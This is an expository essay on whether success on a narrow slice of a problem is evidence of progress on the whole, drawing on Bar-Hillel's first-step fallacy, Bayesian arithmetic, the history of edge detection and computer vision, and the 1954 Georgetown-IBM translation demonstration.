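# Whether solving a narrow part of a complex problem shows progress on the whole

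## Why solving part of a problem may say little about the rest

Research on a hard problem usually starts with a piece of it. A group that wants to build a machine that sees or translates, for example, picks a restricted set of cases and finds a method that works on them. It then has to judge what the result implies about the cases it left out. This is induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. But unlike a pollster, who samples people at random, researchers choose their cases, often because those cases look tractable.

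Solving a narrow part of a problem sometimes shows progress on the whole and sometimes does not. Programs that find edges, the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, did not lead directly to machine vision, and programs that looked words up in a stored dictionary did not lead directly to good translation. But biologists worked out the genetic code largely in one species of bacterium, and it turned out to hold in almost every living thing.

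In what follows, the *domain* is the whole range of cases a research programme says it wants to handle. A *narrow slice* is a restricted set of those cases, or one stage of the task, on which someone has shown that a method works. The sceptical argument then runs like this:

1. A method works on a narrow slice of a domain.
2. Researchers chose that slice, and ease was among their reasons.
3. What makes a slice easy is often the absence of whatever makes the domain hard.
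4. So a method that cannot cope with the hard part will often succeed on the slice anyway.
5. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
6. So success on the slice is, by itself, weak evidence that the method will handle the rest.

The claims about how researchers choose which part of a problem to study, and about what an easy part lacks, are empirical and can be false in a given field. If every case in a field works the same way, the easy cases lack nothing. Researchers also sometimes choose a part because it is cheap to study or because they already have the equipment, and these reasons need not be related to difficulty.

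### Three meanings of "generalise"

The conclusion also depends on what someone means by saying that a result generalises.

*Extension* means handling the rest of the domain by enlarging the same method rather than replacing it. For example, a child who has learned to walk on a hard floor can refine that skill to walk on sand and ice. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* gives this example alongside some from engineering, such as strengthening a bridge to bear a larger load. Starting with the simple, common cases works well when the method can be extended this way.

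*Reuse* means that the partial result becomes part of a later solution that takes a different approach. For example, someone who learned the recorder and later takes up the piano no longer uses the recorder's fingering and breathing, but can still read music.

Solving a narrow part of a problem has *forecast value* if it is evidence about whether, or how soon, anyone will solve the whole problem. For example, a student's marks in school Latin are some evidence of how well she will do in a law degree, even if she never needs Latin there.

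A partial solution often shows one kind of progress without the others. Its method can fail completely on the rest of the problem and still supply a part that everyone later depends on. The result can also help forecast whether the whole problem will be solved, even if it has no technical link to the eventual solution, for instance by showing that the people working on the problem are good at this kind of work. In a fair number of arguments about progress, one person claims that part of the work will be reused while another denies that the method will extend to the whole problem, and both may be right.

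### Why solved parts are a biased sample

People do the easy parts of a problem first, so the unsolved parts are on average harder than the solved ones, and the fraction solved overstates how much of the work is done. For example, someone who fills in 60% of a crossword in ten minutes will probably need more than another seven minutes to finish.

People also choose which successes to show. A well-documented example is STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in the 1960s to solve algebra word problems. The philosopher Dreyfus examined it in detail in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), his attack on the AI research of the period. Bobrow said openly that he chose algebra because a restricted context makes a question-answering system much easier to build, and because equations are a convenient way to store the information.

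STUDENT split each sentence at cue words such as "times", "of" and "equals", treated the pieces as variables, and tried to solve the resulting simultaneous equations. If they had no solution, it split the sentences differently and tried again. Ambiguity is a large part of what makes English hard for a machine, and requiring the pieces to form solvable equations removed most of it. Ordinary conversation has no such requirement. Because STUDENT treated "times" as a cue word, it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

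Dreyfus was a hostile reader, but he took these limits from Bobrow's own text. Bobrow wrote that his program handled a restricted subset of English and defined "understanding" narrowly to match. Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT group, then left out these qualifications when he told readers of *Scientific American* that STUDENT "understands English".

A similar loss can happen within a single paper. Dreyfus points to a 1962 study in which Herbert Simon and Peter Simon examined forced checkmates in chess, positions near the end of a game where one side can win whatever the other does. In their abstract, they did not mention forced checkmates and drew a conclusion about problem solving in chess generally.

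Names have the same effect. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, observed that researchers name benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) after the skills they hope to measure, as with the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Machines beat the human scores on several of these, and news outlets reported that computers read better than people. Mitchell objected that the tests covered very limited versions of the skills. Many also allowed shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the test material that let a system reach right answers without the skill. A method that will never extend to the rest of the problem can therefore score well on such tests, which is the situation in premise 4.

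### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. By 1959, in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, he was arguing against the field's central ambition. He made a more general complaint about AI in the 1960s, in a talk to a special interest group of computer scientists that Dreyfus quotes. Bar-Hillel said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time believe the rest is only a technical exercise. He thought that getting a computer to do something a little was a much smaller step than getting from there to doing it well.

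According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel planned to tell a cybernetics symposium in October 1967 that if a computer plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest well. The day before Bar-Hillel's talk, Seymour Papert of MIT told the same audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt had reached the level of a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in public that he seemed to be wrong.

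Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It made standard moves, each within a second or so. On the tenth move, he deliberately played something no expert would have recommended. The program ran for about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

This is Bar-Hillel's own account of a single game, but the mechanism is plausible. A program can store standard openings, so it can play them well without being able to assess an unfamiliar position, and most of chess consists of unfamiliar positions. The later history of computer chess is a reason not to read too much into this. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Although book moves in the 1960s were poor evidence that a machine would ever do this, they were no evidence against it.

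The argument is Bar-Hillel's, and he probably also called it the "fallacy of the successful first step" or something similar, but this is less certain than later writers suggest because the evidence is other people's reports. Dreyfus, writing only a few years after the talk, credits him with the phrase. But the note to it cites nothing by Bar-Hillel and offers only Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* as an illustration, and the passage that Dreyfus does quote contains the argument without the name. Mitchell says that Bar-Hillel coined the term and cites Dreyfus for the discussion. According to Forbes, Bar-Hillel wrote and talked about "the fallacy of the first step", but the article identifies no text in which he did.

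Bar-Hillel complained that people underestimate how far they have to go. Dreyfus thought this too generous. He argued that calling a result a first step requires a reason to believe that further steps of that kind will eventually reach the goal, and that the AI programs of the 1960s might be leading away from it. He later wrote that climbing a hill gives a person no assurance of reaching the sky. Mitchell quotes a version by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, in which a monkey climbs a tree and someone hails this as progress towards a moon landing.

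Testing Bar-Hillel's claim requires different evidence from testing Dreyfus's. If Bar-Hillel is right, the method may eventually work but take longer than expected, so the relevant evidence is how much effort each improvement takes. Dreyfus's claim is stronger, because it is true only if there is an obstacle that more of the same work will not remove. He proposed that this obstacle was common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing.

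Dreyfus quotes Minsky's reply in order to reject it. Minsky wrote that the narrow range of the programs "does not indicate lack of progress toward generality", because the programs were steps towards ways of handling knowledge. The first half of this seems to me logically right, or nearly so, because the range of a young method may widen.

 The second half assumes what was in dispute, since whether the programs were steps towards anything was the question Dreyfus had asked.

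Such claims continued after the 1960s. Mitchell notes that commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into "cognitive systems", and GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, was called a step toward general intelligence. These claims assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, which she considers the first of four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident.

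### The charge against language models

In *The First-Step Fallacy*, Bergstrom and West reject the belief that surprisingly large recent progress in large language models makes still greater progress inevitable. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text. Bergstrom and West accept that the models will improve somewhat, but give reasons to expect limits. Rare situations hardly appear in the training data, so a self-driving car may hit an overturned trailer that any learner driver would stop for. Human-written text is running out. And as models fill the internet with their own output, later models train on it and get worse, as a photocopy does when it is copied again and again.

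Later progress in mathematics counts against one of their examples. They mocked the promise that models which "can't do math yet" would only get better. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. This does not mean the progress was inevitable, since people can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. But it is a reason not to dismiss "they will only get better" as empty.

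A more general reply is that steady progress is some evidence. Bar-Hillel was objecting to inferences from a single crude demonstration. A run of successes on harder and harder tests, including tests that the developers did not choose, is better evidence, though how much better depends on the measure. A monkey that climbs taller trees every year makes steady progress in metres until it reaches the top of the tallest tree. So a trend helps with forecasting only if the quantity measured keeps tracking what the domain requires. Bergstrom and West's points about rare cases and synthetic data are reasons to think that it will not, but those points need their own evidence, and calling the optimists' inference a fallacy does not strengthen them.

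### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a success should move someone. Let $E$ be the hypothesis that the method extends to the whole domain, and $S$ the observation that it succeeds on the slice. Then

$$P(E \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(S \mid E)\,P(E) + P(S \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

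Suppose, for illustration, that before testing we give a method a 0.2 probability of working on the whole problem. If it would work on the whole problem, it has a 0.95 probability of succeeding on the narrow part. If it wouldn't, it might still succeed on the narrow part, say with probability 0.7 if that part is easy. After a success, the probability that the method works on the whole problem is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.56), or about 0.25, which is five percentage points higher than before the test.

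Now suppose the slice contains the hard part of the domain, so a method that does not extend would succeed only one time in ten. The same calculation gives 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 0.70. Only the choice of slice differs from the previous case.

| Chance of success if the method does not extend | Probability of extension after success | Probability of extension after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
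| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

On the easy slice with the 0.7 chance, success barely raises the probability, but failure cuts it from 0.2 to 0.04 (right-hand column). Easy tests are therefore a reasonable way to discard bad methods with little effort, but a poor way to confirm good ones.

The same formula can account for selective reporting. Suppose a method that does not extend to the whole problem has a 0.3 chance of success on a given part. If the researchers name that part in advance and succeed, the probability that the method extends rises to 0.44. If they instead try five such parts and publish whichever works, and the outcomes are independent, a method that does not extend has about a 0.83 chance of at least one success. A reader who knows only that a success occurred should then put the probability that the method extends at about 0.23, even though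 the published demonstration could look identical in both cases.

Repeated successes strengthen the optimist's case. Five successes on easy slices of the 0.7 kind, all reported and all independent, would raise 0.2 to about 0.54. This is the steady-progress reply in numerical form, and its weak point is the assumption of independence. If all five slices are easy for the same reason, the later successes add very little evidence to the first.

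The calculation covers only whether a method will extend. A method that is unlikely to extend may still be likely to be reused. Forecasting when the domain will be solved, by whatever method, requires a different hypothesis in place of $E$.

In the table, a success never lowers the probability below its starting value of 0.2. The sceptical argument limits how far a success should raise confidence, but gives no reason to lower it. A critic who predicts that the method will fail needs a further reason, such as a failure on harder cases or an identified obstacle. Dreyfus accepted a version of this in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*. He granted that cataloguing AI's failures up to that point did not prove intelligent machines impossible, and rested his case on the human context that he thought programmers could neither ignore nor write down.

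## Edge detection and computer vision

In *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, Canny (1986) defined what a good edge detector would do and then derived a method that comes close to the best possible one. Edge detection also looked like the natural place to start on vision. A cartoonist can draw a recognisable face in a few lines, which suggests that outlines hold much of what matters in a photograph. Canny added a practical reason, which was that edge detection greatly reduces the data that later programs have to process while keeping useful information about object boundaries.

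### How an edge detector works

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A row of the grid might be 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80. Subtracting each number from the one to its right gives 0, 0, 70, 0, 0, and the 70 marks an edge between the third and fourth pixels. The rest of the method deals with problems that arise in real photographs.

Noise is one problem, because neighbouring pixels on the same plain surface rarely have exactly the same value, and subtraction picks up every small difference. University of British Columbia's *Lecture 9* (2024) explains that the usual remedy is to smooth the image first. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, normally with weights from a Gaussian (a bell curve), so that the nearest pixels count most. With crude weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and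 assuming the row continues at both ends with the same values, the example becomes 10, 10, 27.5, 62.5, 80, 80. The differences are now 0, 17.5, 35, 17.5, 0. Averaging partly cancels out the noise, while the edge remains, though lower and wider.

In a full image, the program takes differences along the rows, $I_x$, and along the columns, $I_y$. Together they form the *gradient*, an arrow that points in the direction brightness rises fastest. Its length, $\sqrt{I_x^2 + I_y^2}$, measures how strong the edge is, and the edge runs at right angles to the arrow.

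Smoothing has left three non-zero differences where there is only one edge. The program therefore thins the result by keeping only the points whose gradient is larger than the gradient on either side, along the direction of the arrow. In the example, this removes both 17.5s and leaves the 35.

The program then decides which of the remaining points are strong enough to count as edges. Suppose the strengths along one contour are 35, 22, 18, 24 and 40. A single threshold of 20 breaks the contour at the 18, a fault that Canny called streaking. He used two thresholds instead. With thresholds of 30 and 15, the program first accepts the 35 and the 40, then the weaker points between them, because they exceed 15 and connect to a strong point. It rejects an isolated point of strength 22 elsewhere in the image, which the single threshold would have accepted. Canny set the high threshold at two to three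 times the low one.

He based this design on three criteria for what a detector should achieve. It should miss few real edges and mark few false ones, place its marks close to the centre of the true edge, and mark each edge only once.

Canny turned detection and localisation into formulas. Let $G(x)$ be the brightness profile of an edge, $f(x)$ the filter that the program slides over it, with a reach of $W$ on each side, and $n_0$ the noise level. Then

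$$\text{detection} = \frac{\left|\int_{-W}^{W} G(-x)\,f(x)\,dx\right|}{n_0\sqrt{\int_{-W}^{W} f(x)^2\,dx}} \qquad \text{localisation} = \frac{\left|\int_{-W}^{W} G'(-x)\,f'(x)\,dx\right|}{n_0\sqrt{\int_{-W}^{W} f'(x)^2\,dx}}$$

The detection formula divides the filter's response to the edge by its typical response to noise. The localisation formula is one over the typical distance between the marked edge and the true edge. For a sharp step in brightness, stretching the filter by a factor $w$ multiplies detection by $\sqrt{w}$ and divides localisation by $\sqrt{w}$, so a filter four times as wide picks out edges from noise twice as well but places them half as precisely.

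The product of the two does not change with the filter's width, so Canny could look for the best shape separately from the best size. Taken alone, the product is highest for a very simple filter, the sum of the pixels on one side minus the sum on the other. This filter produces a cluster of peaks on a noisy edge, so it fails the criterion of a single mark. The best shape that also meets that criterion looks much like the slope of a Gaussian. Although the Gaussian version scores about 20% lower on the product and about 10% lower on avoiding multiple marks, Canny used it because it takes far less computation in two dimensions.

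He warned that this could be improved on, even by his own criteria. Still, it was a strong result for the well-defined problem of finding an isolated step in random noise.

### What an edge map leaves out

A sharp change in brightness can have four physical causes: an object ends in front of something farther away, a surface turns a corner, the paint or material changes, or the light changes, as at the border of a shadow.

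The row 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80 might run from a dark table across the rim to a bright floor, or from the shaded part of a table to the sunlit part. The differences between neighbouring values are 0, 0, 70, 0, 0 either way. Better smoothing or thresholds cannot help, because any calculation on the same six numbers gives the same result. Telling a rim from a shadow requires other information, such as the colours over a larger area, a second viewpoint, or knowledge of what tables look like.

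Some boundaries produce no strong edge. *Edge Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss technical university EPFL, includes examples where one texture meets another with little contrast in brightness. It also includes smoothly shaded surfaces where the detector marks edges although nothing ends there. Even the amount of smoothing is hard to choose without knowing what is in the picture. A detector marks every blade of grass after a little smoothing, but after a lot it marks the border of the lawn, slightly out of place. The better setting depends on whether someone cares about the grass or the lawn.

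Canny could state his problem so exactly because he left out what causes an edge. A detector can therefore meet all his criteria without bringing anyone closer to knowing the cause of the edges it finds.

### From blocks to teddy bears

The plan to build vision on top of edges is older than Canny's detector. Roberts (1963) worked on pictures of plain blocks in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*. His system used one program to reduce a photograph to a line drawing and another to interpret the drawing as a three-dimensional scene.

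In *How to See a Simple World*, a study of this line of research, Mackworth (1975) reconstructed how the interpreting program worked. The program could stretch, rotate and join three models: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It searched the drawing for a distinctive fragment, ideally a corner where three faces met, and then looked for a model with a matching one. It paired at least four points in the picture with points on the model and calculated the change of position and shape that would carry one set onto the other. If the error was too large, it tried another match. If the fit was good, it removed that block from the drawing and repeated the process on what was left.

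Mackworth found simple scenes on which this method should fail. For a wedge on top of a box, no model would pass both the corner test and the fitting test, so the program would find nothing. In another scene, it would try the cube first, remove the wrong piece and go wrong from there. He found most such faults by reading the published descriptions rather than running the programs, but his reasoning can be checked line by line. He also judged that, even with blocks, the simple line-following in Roberts's first program was not usually good enough to supply the complete drawing that the second program required, so edge finding was itself a weak point.

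He nevertheless defended the choice of blocks, arguing that a world of flat-sided solids was the simplest one that kept all the essential aspects of the problem, including lighting, support and objects that hide one another. Once programs could deal with those in a simple world, he argued, researchers could move on to "the fuzzy world of teddy bears". His defence clearly explains why a narrow slice might be informative. It also answers the complaint that researchers pick slices without the hard part, because he and his colleagues had tried to include it.

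With hindsight, they kept the named difficulties but removed much of what made each one difficult. When objects have only flat faces and straight edges, a point where three lines meet reveals a great deal about the solid's shape. A teddy bear has hardly any such points. A program with three models can also try each in turn, which would not work for the many thousands of kinds of object that people recognise.

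The best-known document of the period is *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a July memo that set out a plan for MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". By the end of July, the system was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects such as cigarette packets with writing on them, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

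Computer scientists like to say that MIT expected a few students to solve vision in one summer. *50 years of computer vision*, a message on an academic mailing list, disputes this. Its author recalls Marvin Minsky telling a class that the group was not so naive and had a specific, limited project in mind. This account is secondhand, and Minsky was an interested party, but the wording of the memo supports it. The timetable was still very optimistic. Papert allowed about a month to go from bricks on a plain background to cups and tools with complex surfaces, which is most of the way from the narrow problem to the whole one.

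Papert proposed to start from surfaces, so the memo is a poor example of faith in edges. The program would first find regions of constant colour or texture and only later trace their borders. The memo's division of the work bears more on whether partial success generalises. Papert wrote that the group chose the task partly because it would divide into sub-problems that people could work on independently. That is a sensible way to organise a summer's work, but it assumes that the parts of vision are separable. Mackworth warned against this assumption nine years later. He thought the most important question was how to make a program's different kinds of knowledge work together.

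### Marr's sketches

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who moved to MIT in the 1970s, made edges the starting point of a theory of vision. He proposed that vision builds a series of descriptions. The first, the *primal sketch*, records edges and simple groupings of them. Further processes use it to compute a *2½-D sketch*, which describes the distance and slant of visible surfaces relative to the viewer. A full three-dimensional description of objects comes last. Marr started with changes in brightness because, he argued, the early stages have to work with what a program can compute from an image, and only the later stages can follow the needs of recognition.

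In 1980 Marr and Ellen Hildreth published a theory of the edge-finding stage. Their detector smooths the image and then takes differences twice. In the smoothed example above, the first differences were 0, 17.5, 35, 17.5, 0. The differences of those are 17.5, 17.5, −17.5, −17.5, and the edge lies where the sign changes. They ran filters of several widths and reasoned that these should often locate an edge in the same place, because the physical causes of edges have definite locations. Canny noted that their detector is almost identical to his in one dimension. His does better in two dimensions because it measures change only across the edge, while theirs also measures change along the edge, which adds only noise.

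Both detectors leave most of Marr's programme undone, including grouping, which means deciding which edges belong to the same object. Adolfo Guzman, who is also on the staff list in Papert's memo, wrote a program in the late 1960s that grouped the regions of a finished line drawing by looking at the junctions between lines. Mackworth reported that it needed new rules almost continually to handle exceptions, and that it tended to mistake holes for separate objects. He thought the flaw was basic, because Guzman was using local features of the picture as evidence about the whole scene.

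When one object partly hides another, the contour between them belongs to the nearer object, but an edge map does not record which side is nearer. Shadows and highlights add edges that belong to no object. Recognition then requires deciding which lines to explain and which known object to explain them with, which Mackworth called perhaps the archetypal problem of artificial intelligence. Progress in edge detection did little to solve these problems, because each starts from the edges and requires information they do not contain.

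### Scoring edges against people's outlines

In the early 2000s, researchers at Berkeley made it possible to measure how far detected edges were from the boundaries people see. They asked several volunteers to divide each photograph into 2 to 30 parts of about equal importance, each representing a thing or part of a thing. A detector's score measures how well its edges match the lines the volunteers drew, within a small tolerance.

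The score combines *precision* ($P$), the share of the detector's marks that fall on a human outline, with *recall* ($R$), the share of the human outlines that the detector finds. The formula is $F = 2PR/(P + R)$. For example, a detector that finds three quarters of the outlines, with half of its marks correct, scores 0.6.

Canny's detector also scores roughly that on the 500-image version of the benchmark. People score about 0.80 when the researchers compare each person's outlines with those of the others. The gap comes largely from leaves, stripes and shadows, where the detector marks real, sharp changes in brightness that people leave out.

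Better detectors narrowed the gap by learning from the human outlines. An early one placed discs of three sizes over each point in the image, cut each disc in half at eight angles, and compared the brightness, colour and texture of the two halves. A statistical model trained on the volunteers' drawings then turned these comparisons into a probability that a person would draw a line there. Neural networks followed, and in 2016 and 2017 several passed the human figure, with scores of about 0.81.

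A network can outscore people on this task without seeing better than they do. People disagree mostly because one draws the windows of a house and another draws only the house, and a network that has learned from many people's drawings can predict the consensus better than any one person matches it. Researchers built several of the best networks by taking ones that others had already trained to recognise objects and adjusting them to draw outlines. Progress on boundaries thus came from progress on recognition rather than from improvements to Canny, the reverse of the order that the edge-first plan assumed.

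Detecting edges in Canny's sense remains a separate research task. In *Boundary Attention*, Polansky, Herrmann and colleagues (2024) built a small network that finds lines between areas of uniform colour but does not distinguish a shirt's outline from its stripes. It has 207,000 parameters, against roughly 300 million in a recent detector of meaningful boundaries. They trained it on computer-generated circles and triangles with added noise, and it worked on real photographs taken in poor light.

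In this example, a method built on a very narrow set of cases extended successfully to a much wider one, presumably because a noisy border between two colours poses the same problem in a drawing of a triangle as in a photograph of a street. But the wider set still includes only low-level edges, and even there, Polansky and colleagues describe recovering precise contours from noisy images as an open challenge, nearly four decades after Canny's work.

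### Recognition by another route

Object recognition made a major advance in 2012 without an edge detector. The ImageNet contest required programs to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories and supplied 1.2 million labelled examples for training. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network later called AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Accuracy was lower in later tests on newly collected photographs, but the advance over earlier methods was real.

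AlexNet starts training with random numbers in all its layers. A procedure compares the network's output with the correct label and slightly adjusts every number, from the last layer back to the first, in the direction that would have reduced the error. AlexNet's designers did not program it to detect edges, but when they displayed the filters in its first layer, many had become detectors for edges and stripes at particular angles, much like those that engineers had designed by hand. Others responded to patches of colour.

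Marr's supporters can take some encouragement from this, because if a system learns edge-like filters without being designed to, measuring edges is probably a good first step in seeing. But similar filters appear when researchers train simple networks only to describe patches of natural photographs efficiently, with no objects to recognise. The filters are therefore better evidence of what photographs are like than of how to get from edges to objects. They make up one of AlexNet's eight layers, and the other seven get from edges to objects, which the earlier programmes had no method for doing.

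The networks that followed also did not use edges as Marr's programme would lead one to expect. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet did so about 22% of the time. It had edge-like filters in its first layer, but it mostly did not use them to assemble outlines.

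This finding applies to the networks of the 2010s, and it was not a fixed limit. Geirhos and colleagues raised the rate of choosing shape to about 81% by retraining the same network on pictures with scrambled textures. In 2023 a much larger Google model, with 22 billion parameters, chose the shape in about 87% of cases. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude in 2019 that networks could only ever recognise textures, although preferring shape on such pictures is not the same as seeing like a person.

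General models can now do some edge detection too. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their video-generation model, Veo 3, could trace the edges in a photograph on request. It had not been trained specifically for this task, and specialised edge detectors still did better.

### What carried over

Nobody achieved general recognition by extending edge detection, either by enlarging an edge detector or by adding more hand-built stages on top of one. The methods that worked on blocks depended on straight lines and a few known shapes, so researchers had to replace them to handle ordinary photographs.

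Edge detection is still being reused, however. According to EPFL, Canny's detector remains useful in factories, where engineers can adjust its settings to the scene, because it is fast and needs no training data. It can also help a program track a known object as it moves. The program starts with a rough guess of the object's position and works out where its outline should appear. It then searches outwards from that outline for the nearest edges, shifts its guess to reduce the distances, and repeats until the guess settles. A more sophisticated version of this tracking method is due to fly in 2028 on a mission to capture a dead satellite and bring it out of orbit. The European Space Agency does not yet trust neural networks with that job, so the mission will include them only as a demonstration.

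In these uses, the engineers already know which object they are looking for and roughly where it is. That knowledge supplies what the edge map lacks, so they don't need to solve recognition or most of the grouping problem. This suggests that a partial result is most likely to be used where the answer to the rest of the problem is already known. Modern recognition systems reuse edges only in a looser sense, since they learn similar filters and take nothing directly from Canny's work.

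Edge detection also had little forecast value. Canny's 1986 detector would have worked equally well whether machines were five or fifty years from recognising everyday objects, because it did not depend on anything that recognition still lacked. Its success should therefore hardly have changed anyone's forecast of when recognition would arrive. The advance came 26 years later and depended on large collections of labelled photographs, faster processors and better ways of training networks, which would have been more useful for a forecaster to watch.

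### The reply from Marr's defenders

Someone sympathetic to Marr can object that the failure of particular edge-based programs does not refute his central idea. He argued that vision needs explicit descriptions between the pixels and the final answer, and he never thought that edges alone would yield objects.

In *Hybrid primal sketch* (2025), Forbus, Chen and colleagues defend a version of this view. They concede that some of Marr's hypotheses did not work out, particularly about biology, but they think he was right about the general flow from edges to regions to hypotheses about the world. They also suspect that today's large models lose something by going from image to answer without such explicit steps.

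Their own system uses modern networks to find the objects or regions in a picture. It treats each one as if someone had drawn and labelled it by hand, then computes how they relate, such as whether one overlaps or lies inside another. It learns new categories by comparing the resulting descriptions and keeping what they share. A person can read the descriptions and see why the system gave an answer.

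On a set of colouring-book pictures with only ten examples in each of 19 categories, the system was right 37% of the time, compared with 21% for a standard network already trained on other photographs and about 5% for guessing. On handwritten digits, however, the approach levelled off at about 85% after 500 examples of each digit, while a network from the 1990s reached 99% with more data. Explicit descriptions therefore seem to help when examples are scarce but lose their advantage when examples are plentiful.

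The most relevant test used 490 food web diagrams, in which arrows show which animal eats which. Forbus and colleagues scored systems on how well they extracted these relations, using the same formula as the Berkeley benchmark. They also gave their system's findings to the large models as extra text.

| System | Score alone | Score with the hybrid system's findings added |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid primal sketch | 56.0% | n/a |
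| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.7% | 77.3% |

Every large model in the experiment, including several not in the table, improved with the extra information. Adding only the text labels from the diagrams helped less, so the spatial relations accounted for some of the improvement. This supports the claim that explicit descriptions can add something the models lacked. But in the table the benefit shrinks as the model gets better, from about nine percentage points to less than one. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the best of them may well gain nothing. The argument for explicit descriptions may then be that people can inspect them, which is a real advantage but does not show that vision requires them.

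The system also gives edges a much smaller role than Marr did. To divide up the food web pictures, it relies mainly on a network from Meta that was trained on over a billion outlined regions in 11 million images. It uses an edge detector only to find thin arrows that the other components tend to miss. Every later step depends on the output of these components, and Forbus and colleagues report that natural photographs remain the most difficult images for their approach.

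## The 1954 Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration

The first public demonstration of machine translation covered an even narrower part of its problem than early vision research did with blocks. Its designers chose every sentence in advance and stored only the words those sentences needed. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English versions a few seconds later. The program had a dictionary of 250 entries and six rules for choosing and ordering the English words.

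IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), put the number of sentences at more than sixty. Most described chemical processes, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". About a dozen were on general subjects, and newspapers preferred these, especially "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The historian John Hutchins, whose *The first public demonstration of machine translation* is the fullest reconstruction, found 65 sentences in various accounts, or 61 if minor variants count as one.

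### The case for a small experiment

Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown University's language institute, had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials when many people thought it would not work. He went to Bar-Hillel's 1952 conference sceptical of machine translation and left wanting to try it. He proposed an experiment "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications" instead of working out a large part of the problem in theory.

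Dostert had a good case for a simple test. Until then, researchers had worked on machine translation only on paper or with punched-card simulations. *Language Translation by Machine* (Macdonald, 1954) reports that Dostert thought only such a test could end many hypothetical disputes. It would also expose practical problems that nobody could see from theory. Computers of the time mostly did calculations for physics and engineering, and in *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (1955), Peter Sheridan, the IBM mathematician who wrote the program, describes having to work out how to represent letters as numbers and how to find a word on a magnetic drum.

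In *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* (1967), Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who devised the rules, described the limited aim of testing feasibility with rules that were "maximally simple but realistic" and that a computer could run.

Before Sheridan programmed the rules, Dostert and Garvin tested them on people who knew no Russian. Each person looked up the words of a sentence in a set of cards, followed the numbered instructions, and after about five minutes had the correct English. Macdonald wrote that the Georgetown men then knew they were on the right track. The trial showed that the instructions left nothing to the reader's judgement for those sentences, but it could not show how many more instructions other sentences would need.

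### How the program translated

The method was an early form of *lookup-based translation*, which retrieves stored equivalents for words or phrases and adjusts them with a few rules. Each dictionary entry paired a Russian word, stem or ending with one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The program looked up each word in the sentence. If the whole word was not in the dictionary, the program took the longest matching stem and looked up the remainder as an ending.

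The program then used the codes to choose between the English equivalents and put them in order. The first code determined which rule the program applied. The second and third codes were labels that the program looked for when it applied a rule to a neighbouring word.

| First code | What the program looks for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Prints the first equivalent in the original order |
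| 110 | 21 on the previous word | Swaps the two words if it finds 21 |
| 121 | 221 or 222 on the ending or word that follows | Prints the first equivalent for 221, the second for 222 |
| 131 | 23 on the stem or word before | Prints the second equivalent if it finds 23; otherwise prints the first and moves it forward |
| 141 | 241 or 242 on the previous word | Prints the first equivalent for 241, the second for 242 |
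| 151 | 25 on the next word | Prints the second equivalent if it finds 25; otherwise prints the first |

IBM illustrated the rules with the phrase *nauka o*. *Nauka* means "science", and the dictionary gave *o* two meanings, "about" and "of". The first code for *o* was 141, so the program went back to *nauka* and looked for 241 or 242. It found 242, chose the second meaning, and printed "science of".

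The program had no information about what a science is. It printed "of" because Garvin had given *nauka* the code 242. Another sentence began *Vyedutsya pyeryegovori o*, literally "are conducted negotiations about". In the dictionary entries that Hutchins reprints, *pyeryegovori* ("negotiations") has the code 241, so this time the program translated *o* as "about". *Pyeryegovori* also has the code 110, and the verb before it has 21, so the program swapped the two words and printed "Negotiations are conducted about an armistice".

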